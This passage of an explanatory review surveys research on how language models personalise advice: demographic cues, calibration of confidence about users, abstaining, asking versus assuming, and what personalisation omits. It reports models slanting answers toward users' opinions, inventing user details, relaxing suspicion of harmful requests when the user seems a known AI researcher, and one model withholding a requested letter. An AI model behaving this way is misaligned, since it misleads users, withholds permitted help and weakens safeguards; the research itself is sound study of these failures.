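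In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether they contained hints about the user, such as a Kwanzaa celebration or teenage slang, and then asked five models to recommend films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed all five models' recommendations, while hints that the user was white did not change any model's. The more a hint changed the activations in certain layers, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87.

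When the researchers suppressed the pattern linked to race in one model at a strength of 5, the highest they tried, the share of films associated with the hinted race fell by about 13 percentage points. A strength of 1 deletes the pattern, but a strength of 5 reverses it and makes it four times as large, so deletion alone would have a smaller effect. Still, suppressing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect, and telling the model to ignore demographics usually worked less well than suppressing the race pattern.

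Yan and colleagues are careful not to claim that the models first guessed the user's race. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model may recommend related films without concluding anything about who the user is. The researchers also point out that some of these changes are useful, such as recommending suitable films to a child.

### How much the topic explains

In real conversations, the subject seems to affect a model's advice far more than the user's group does. Neplenbroek and colleagues added unrelated questions to the end of real conversations, such as what salary the user should request or whether they should see a doctor. Some groups got significantly different advice, but the differences were small. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between groups, but could differ by $20,000 between two individual conversations.

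The table shows how much Gemma's salary recommendations differed, on average, between pairs of users.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Users from the same group who discussed the same topic got salaries about $1,500 apart, which means much of the variation came from something else in the conversations. Discussing different topics added about $180 to that difference, and being from different groups added at most $14.

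Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while conversations about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Younger users talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. The advice can therefore be worse for a group even if the model never guesses who belongs to it. In that case, correcting the model's guess about the user's age would not help.

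Results also depend on how researchers signal a person's identity. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six signals in seven models and tested for differences by age, gender and race on each of eight tasks, making 24 combinations. It found significant differences in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the identity, in nine when the model saw a real person's earlier conversation, and in only one when the system prompt (the operator's background instructions) contained a name typical of the group.

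A statement such as "I am 27" may produce the largest effect because the model treats it as a request for tailored advice. Tests that state an identity outright can therefore overstate the effect for users who never mention theirs. The nine differences found with real conversations are less certain than they look. Weeber and colleagues used only five conversations per group and didn't control their topics, so one unusual conversation could have shifted a whole group's results.

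### Names, memory and recognised individuals

A name can suggest a user's gender or ethnicity without changing the topic. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind on real users' requests, using OpenAI's own ChatGPT data. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, often because its Memory feature had saved one. The researchers took the first message of a conversation, generated answers for users with different names, and had a language model judge whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

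Answers vary at random, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. Suppose users called Mary and John are each equally likely to get suggestions about teaching or engineering. In a quarter of pairs, Mary will get teaching and John engineering, and the reverse will happen just as often. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of reverse pairs from the share of stereotyped pairs, which gives zero in this example.

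For gender, the remaining rate was below 0.1% across ordinary requests. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% in the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but stayed below 1% in the others. Answer quality did not differ significantly between groups. The judge agreed well with human raters about gender but less well about race, so the results for race are less reliable.

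These figures measure the effect of a name alone. Both answers in each pair responded to the same message, so the method can't detect differences caused by what people talk about or how they write. ChatGPT's memory now stores much more than a name about many users.

Some models can recognise an individual user as well as the user's group. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that programs such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the prompt, and that models can identify some authors from writing style alone. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, models including Claude Sonnet 5 could become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests and report less confidence about their own behaviour. The effects varied between models and individuals. A researcher who tests a model from a personal account may therefore see behaviour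 that other users would not.

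## Measurements of how sure models are and whether they ask

A wrong guess that a user dislikes early flights does little harm if the assistant presents it as a guess, but more if the assistant books the noon flight without saying why. Researchers therefore measure how confident models are in their guesses about people and whether they check them before acting.

### How researchers measure confidence

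The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, such as the chance that this user would pay $90 extra to leave at noon. Researchers can also read token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model must write "1" for a like or "0" for a dislike, and assigns 0.45 to "1" and 0.15 to "0", its confidence in a like is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. This number may reflect how firmly the model settles on an answer rather than its estimate of how likely that answer is, as with the flight-trained models that looked more decisive than their Bayesian teacher.

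Users rarely see either number, so other tests examine the reply itself. A model abstains if it declines to answer because it lacks information. It makes an unflagged assumption if it presents a guess as fact, as in "Here are three cheap hotels" when the user hasn't mentioned price. Adding "I've assumed you want to keep the cost down" flags the assumption and gives the user a chance to object.

The Brier score is a common way to score probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

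- If it always says 90%, the average cost is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33.
- If it always says 60%, the average cost is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

Always saying 50% would cost 0.25, so the overconfident model scores worse than one that expresses no opinion at all.

Calibration error measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gaps across groups. If two models are both right 60% of the time, one whose confidence is always 90% has an error of 0.30, and one whose confidence is always 60% has an error of zero. But a low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, because a model with 60% confidence about everyone can't distinguish one user from another.

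### Calibration studies of individual people

Most calibration research uses questions that have a correct answer. On such questions, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assigned up to 60% confidence to some of their own wrong answers, but almost no confidence to wrong answers from the user.

Few studies test how well calibrated models are when they predict what a particular person will do. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They showed two small Ministral models between 3 and 72 of a person's past reactions to comments on a Luxembourgish news site, then asked whether that person would like or dislike another comment. They compared the models with a simple rule that uses only the share of likes among the person's past reactions.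 They also trained both models on about 57,000 reactions from other users.

| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's past share of likes | 59.0% | 65.8% | 63.5% | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 66.3% | 64.8% | 0.281 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 0.294 |
| Ministral 3 3B, trained | 70.9% | 73.0% | 64.3% | 0.188 |
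| Ministral 3 8B, trained | 75.8% | 78.3% | 66.2% | 0.162 |

The untrained 8B model was about 74% confident on average but right 54% of the time. Its confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors, because it was almost as high for wrong predictions as for right ones.

Some of the errors probably came from a bad prior. About 61% of reactions were likes, so always predicting a like would have beaten both untrained models. The 3B model ranked likes above dislikes better than chance, but its predictions were right less than half the time, which suggests it predicted too many dislikes.

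When given a longer history, the untrained 8B model became more accurate and less confident. It had started out far too confident, so both changes brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. Schwager and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that confidence does not follow accuracy.

Training nearly eliminated the calibration error, which fell from 0.200 to 0.006 for the 8B model. But an assistant seldom has thousands of other people's answers to the same kind of question. The study also covers only one family of small models, which read mostly Luxembourgish comments without the articles they were about. It can't show how overconfident the leading models are about their users.

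Other evidence is patchy. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that most models' token probabilities were poorly calibrated when the models predicted individuals' survey answers, and that asking a model to write out a probability for every possible answer worked best. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found that models judging a person's preferences from a short description often disagreed with that person. But the models were right about 80% of the time when they said they were highly certain, so their stated confidence was somewhat informative. Arcanjo and colleagues had a model give ranges for people's trade-offs, and the ranges were far too narrow.

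A system can also be designed to track its uncertainty about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that doing so reduced calibration error from 0.084 to 0.027 on preferences from the PRISM conversations. The Brier score improved only from 0.240 to 0.224, while always predicting 50% would score 0.25. The system's confidence therefore matched its accuracy more closely, but its ability to predict preferences remained limited.

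### When the information is missing

A model that lacks information about someone should abstain or ask. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave models profiles of several people and asked about someone who was sometimes not among them. When the person was absent, Gemini 3.6 Flash abstained only 9% of the time at its medium setting and 4.5% at its high setting. Training Qwen2.5-Omni 7B with rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy from 39% to 48% when the person was present, but lowered its abstention rate from 23% to 7% when the person was absent. These questions were about facts rather than values, but the same kind of training could also teach an assistant to guess at people's values.

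Giving a model some information about a user can make it more likely to invent other details. Litvak and Leqi (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, wrote profiles of ten imaginary people and had five models answer 30 requests for advice from each. The models invented details in 0% to 1% of replies without a profile, and in between 3.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 11.7% (Qwen3-235B) of replies with one.

The models also mentioned fewer gaps in what they knew when they had a profile. Part of this drop is justified because the profile had filled some of the gaps, so the invented details are better evidence of overconfidence.

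Litvak and Leqi then added a list of things the model might not know, such as the user's health, deadlines, dependants and feelings, with each entry either filled in or marked unknown. Given both the profile and the list, models invented details in 1.7% to 4.0% of replies and asked more questions. In one case, a 67-year-old in remission from cancer wanted a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the letter when it had only the profile. Given the list as well, it didn't write the letter and asked whether he had spoken to his oncologist. The question could matter a great deal, but the assistant could have asked it and still written the letter.

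### Acting on an uncertain preference

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models change their approach when a preference becomes doubtful. The benchmark treats a preference as established if the user has stated it and not contradicted it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In one conversation, a woman who normally books three-star hotels is planning a reunion and mentions that the group might spend more this time but hasn't decided. A good reply asks whether to stick to three stars or look one step higher.

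The researchers first had people make about 1,500 choices between replies in five languages. People picked the reply that acted directly on the preference 90.4% of the time when the preference was established, 8.5% when it was uncertain and 6.2% when it had been revised. In the uncertain cases, they preferred replies that asked a question, checked the old preference or offered several options. After a revision, they also liked replies that acknowledged the change.

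The benchmark itself has 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 simulated users. It defines seven kinds of error.

| Error | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Epistemic overreach | Builds its reply on an unflagged assumption about the user, or wrongly treats the user as having changed their mind |
| Failure to probe | Answers confidently and ignores an unresolved hint about what the user wants |
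| Staleness | Acts on a preference the user has since dropped |
| Over-personalisation | Brings up a known preference where it is irrelevant |
| Over-probing | Asks about something the user has already settled |
| Need mismatch | Gives practical advice to someone who wants sympathy |
| Style mismatch | Replies in a manner the user has objected to |

In one example of epistemic overreach, an Android user asks how to automate something on their phone, and the reply assumes they want to switch from Spotify to YouTube Music.

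Dey and colleagues do not report how often each model commits epistemic overreach. It makes up 28.2% of the wrong options in their multiple-choice test, but that figure describes the test, not the models' behaviour. People who classified the models' failed replies attributed 16.7% of the failures on uncertain preferences to epistemic overreach and about 40% to failure to probe. If those failures were typical, epistemic overreach was the main fault in roughly one in ten of all replies about an uncertain preference.

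The rates for each model measure something broader, the share of all replies in each state whose main strategy was one that people had favoured for that state. The fourth column is more lenient and counts any reply that used a suitable strategy, even if it wasn't the main one.

| Model | Established | Uncertain | Uncertain, lenient | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 62% | 66% | 68% |
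| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 45% | 58% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89% | 39% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 35% | 58% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 29% | 39% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75% | 22% | 29% | 24% |

On average, 59% of replies about an uncertain preference mainly acted on it. Some replies can list three-star hotels and then ask whether the user would like something better this time. The stricter rule may count such a reply as a failure, although many users would be happy with it, which is why the lenient scores matter. Even under the lenient rule, the models did much worse when the preference was uncertain than when it was established.

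The models were better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. When they chose from four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one 82% of the time for uncertain preferences, where guessing would give 50%. Telling a model that the preference was uncertain improved its own replies by only 0.4 percentage points, but telling it which strategy to use raised the share of suitable replies from 37% to 93%. The models could follow the right strategy, but uncertainty about a preference rarely led them to choose it.

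Training can help. When the researchers rewarded four small models for representing in their activations the strategy people preferred for each state, the average share of suitable replies rose from 48.0% to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Language models wrote the conversations and judged the replies, so none of these figures show how often real users would have objected.

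### When asking beats assuming

Suppose an assistant earns 1 point for a right guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, and asking first loses 0.2 but always reveals the right answer. If the guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. Asking earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Guessing earns more only if *p* is above 0.9, so the assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure.

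A model that is 95% sure of its guess expects to earn 0.9 by acting, more than the 0.8 it would earn by asking, so it doesn't ask. If it is right only 60% of the time, it earns 0.2 on average. A calibrated model that made the same guesses would have asked and earned 0.8. Overconfidence therefore lowers what a model earns even when its guesses are no worse.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess loses 5 points, perhaps because the ticket is non-refundable, the assistant should ask unless it is about 97% sure.

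### What a question is worth

Not every question is worth asking, even when the assistant is unsure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model estimate how much each possible question would improve its decision:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, how each would change those probabilities, and what it would then do. It asks the most useful question if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and otherwise acts.

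For the traveller with the two cheap flights, there is a 60% chance that they watch fares, a 30% chance that they avoid early departures and a 10% chance that an employer caps the fare. The cheap dawn flight suits a traveller who watches fares or has a fare cap, so recommending it scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Asking "Do you mind leaving early?" would settle the choice and raise the average score to 1, so the question is worth 0.6.

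Asking whether an employer caps the fare would not improve the assistant's expected result. There is a 10% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the dawn flight is certainly right and earns 1. If the answer is no, the dawn flight is right two times in three and earns 1/3 on average. The expected result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, the same as without asking. The assistant would learn something about the traveller but would recommend the dawn flight either way. VISTA chose survey questions by how much they would improve its predictions, and had no such decision to consider.

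Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task. The next table shows Gemini's average reward on a mixture of guessing animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnosing diseases, worth 10.

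| Cost of each question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

When questions carried a high penalty, the method led the model to ask some whose benefit was smaller than the penalty. Under the formula, the model should act when no question's expected benefit exceeds its penalty, so the error probably came from the model overestimating how much the answers would help. The calculation relies on the model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found were reasonably calibrated for animals but less so for diseases. A model that is too sure of its first guess would instead underestimate the benefit of asking.

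The researchers describe the method as having no parameters to tune, but someone still has to decide how much a question burdens the user. In these experiments, they set that value.

### Discovering preferences the user has not mentioned

The calculation also assumes that the assistant has thought of the right question. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find preferences they have no hint of. GPT-4o played a user with one to three hidden preferences, who answered truthfully but volunteered little. Four small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could ask up to ten questions. After each answer, the model attempted the task and GPT-4o judged whether the result met every preference.

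Success depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. Each model had up to ten attempts, and the test stopped at the first satisfactory one. An assistant booking a flight may have only one attempt.

In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisine, then formality. Its third question, about dietary needs, revealed that the user avoided spicy food. Qwen2.5 7B followed the user's interest in Indian food with questions about regions, local dishes and festivals, and asked about dietary needs only in its fifth question. Its questions were all sensible, but most explored a preference the user had already revealed.

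Models often made mistakes even after finding the preference. The most common errors were neglecting or contradicting it later in the conversation and applying it only partly in the answer.

Models did better when users could react to a draft. In a summarising task, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini met all the preferences 64% to 80% of the time when the user only answered questions, and 80% to 100% of the time when the user could comment on a draft summary at each turn. Tsaknakis and colleagues consider such active users unrealistic. That may be true if users must volunteer every preference at the start, but many people find it easier to say what is wrong with a draft than to describe in advance what they want.

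### What personalisation leaves out

An assistant that offers several options can still help someone whose values it guessed wrong. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models offered fewer useful options when they had a user profile. The researchers combined 50 profiles with 100 requests for advice and pooled the models' suggestions into a list of about 20 options per request. They marked which options would be useful to each person and measured how many of those the models included.

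Across 13 models, the average share of useful options fell from 81.3% without a profile to 43.5% with one, and was 39.6% with both a profile and memories of past conversations. For GPT-5.4, the share fell from 87.4% without a profile to 34.2% with one. The useful options that models left out also varied with the person's gender, age and health.

Personalisation is partly meant to leave things out. The measure doesn't account for which options are best, so a reply with the three best of ten useful options would score only 30%, even though a busy user might prefer it to a longer one. But if the assistant has misread the person, a short list also leaves out the alternatives that would have revealed the mistake.

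Profiles also led some models to bring up personal details irrelevant to the question. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant details, GPT-5.4 mini scored 97.3 with a profile, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.7. Models also leaned towards the user's opinions when they should have stayed neutral. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, the slant reversed in 94.8% of these replies.

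Models left out most of the irrelevant details when asked to consider first whether they needed the profile. With a profile and memories, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model can evidently stop mentioning its assumptions about a user while they still narrow its advice, which makes them harder for the user to notice.

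### The case against constant asking

Dey and colleagues found that when a preference was already settled, people chose a reply that asked an open question 2.4% of the time and one that checked the preference 2.0% of the time. This is the clearest measured evidence against having an assistant ask about everything to avoid wrong guesses. People were comparing single replies, so the figures don't show how patience wears out over a long conversation. Dong and colleagues argue that too many questions frustrate users and may draw out sensitive information, but they did not measure either effect.

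The effect of asking questions on usefulness can also depend on when researchers measure it. Litvak and Leqi's list of unknowns lowered the usefulness of the models' first replies by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, because the models asked questions before helping. Once the models had received answers and replied again, the list raised usefulness. However, the answers came from complete written profiles, and real people don't have one to consult.

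People often cannot say what they value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people may work out their preferences only when they face a choice, so they may not be able to say how much an evening at home is worth to them. Suppose the user's answer points to the right option only 85% of the time. Asking then earns 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the assistant should ask only when it is less than 75% sure. Questions about a choice at hand are probably easier to answer. The traveller may not know how they trade money against sleep in general, but they can say whether they want a dawn flight or a noon flight.
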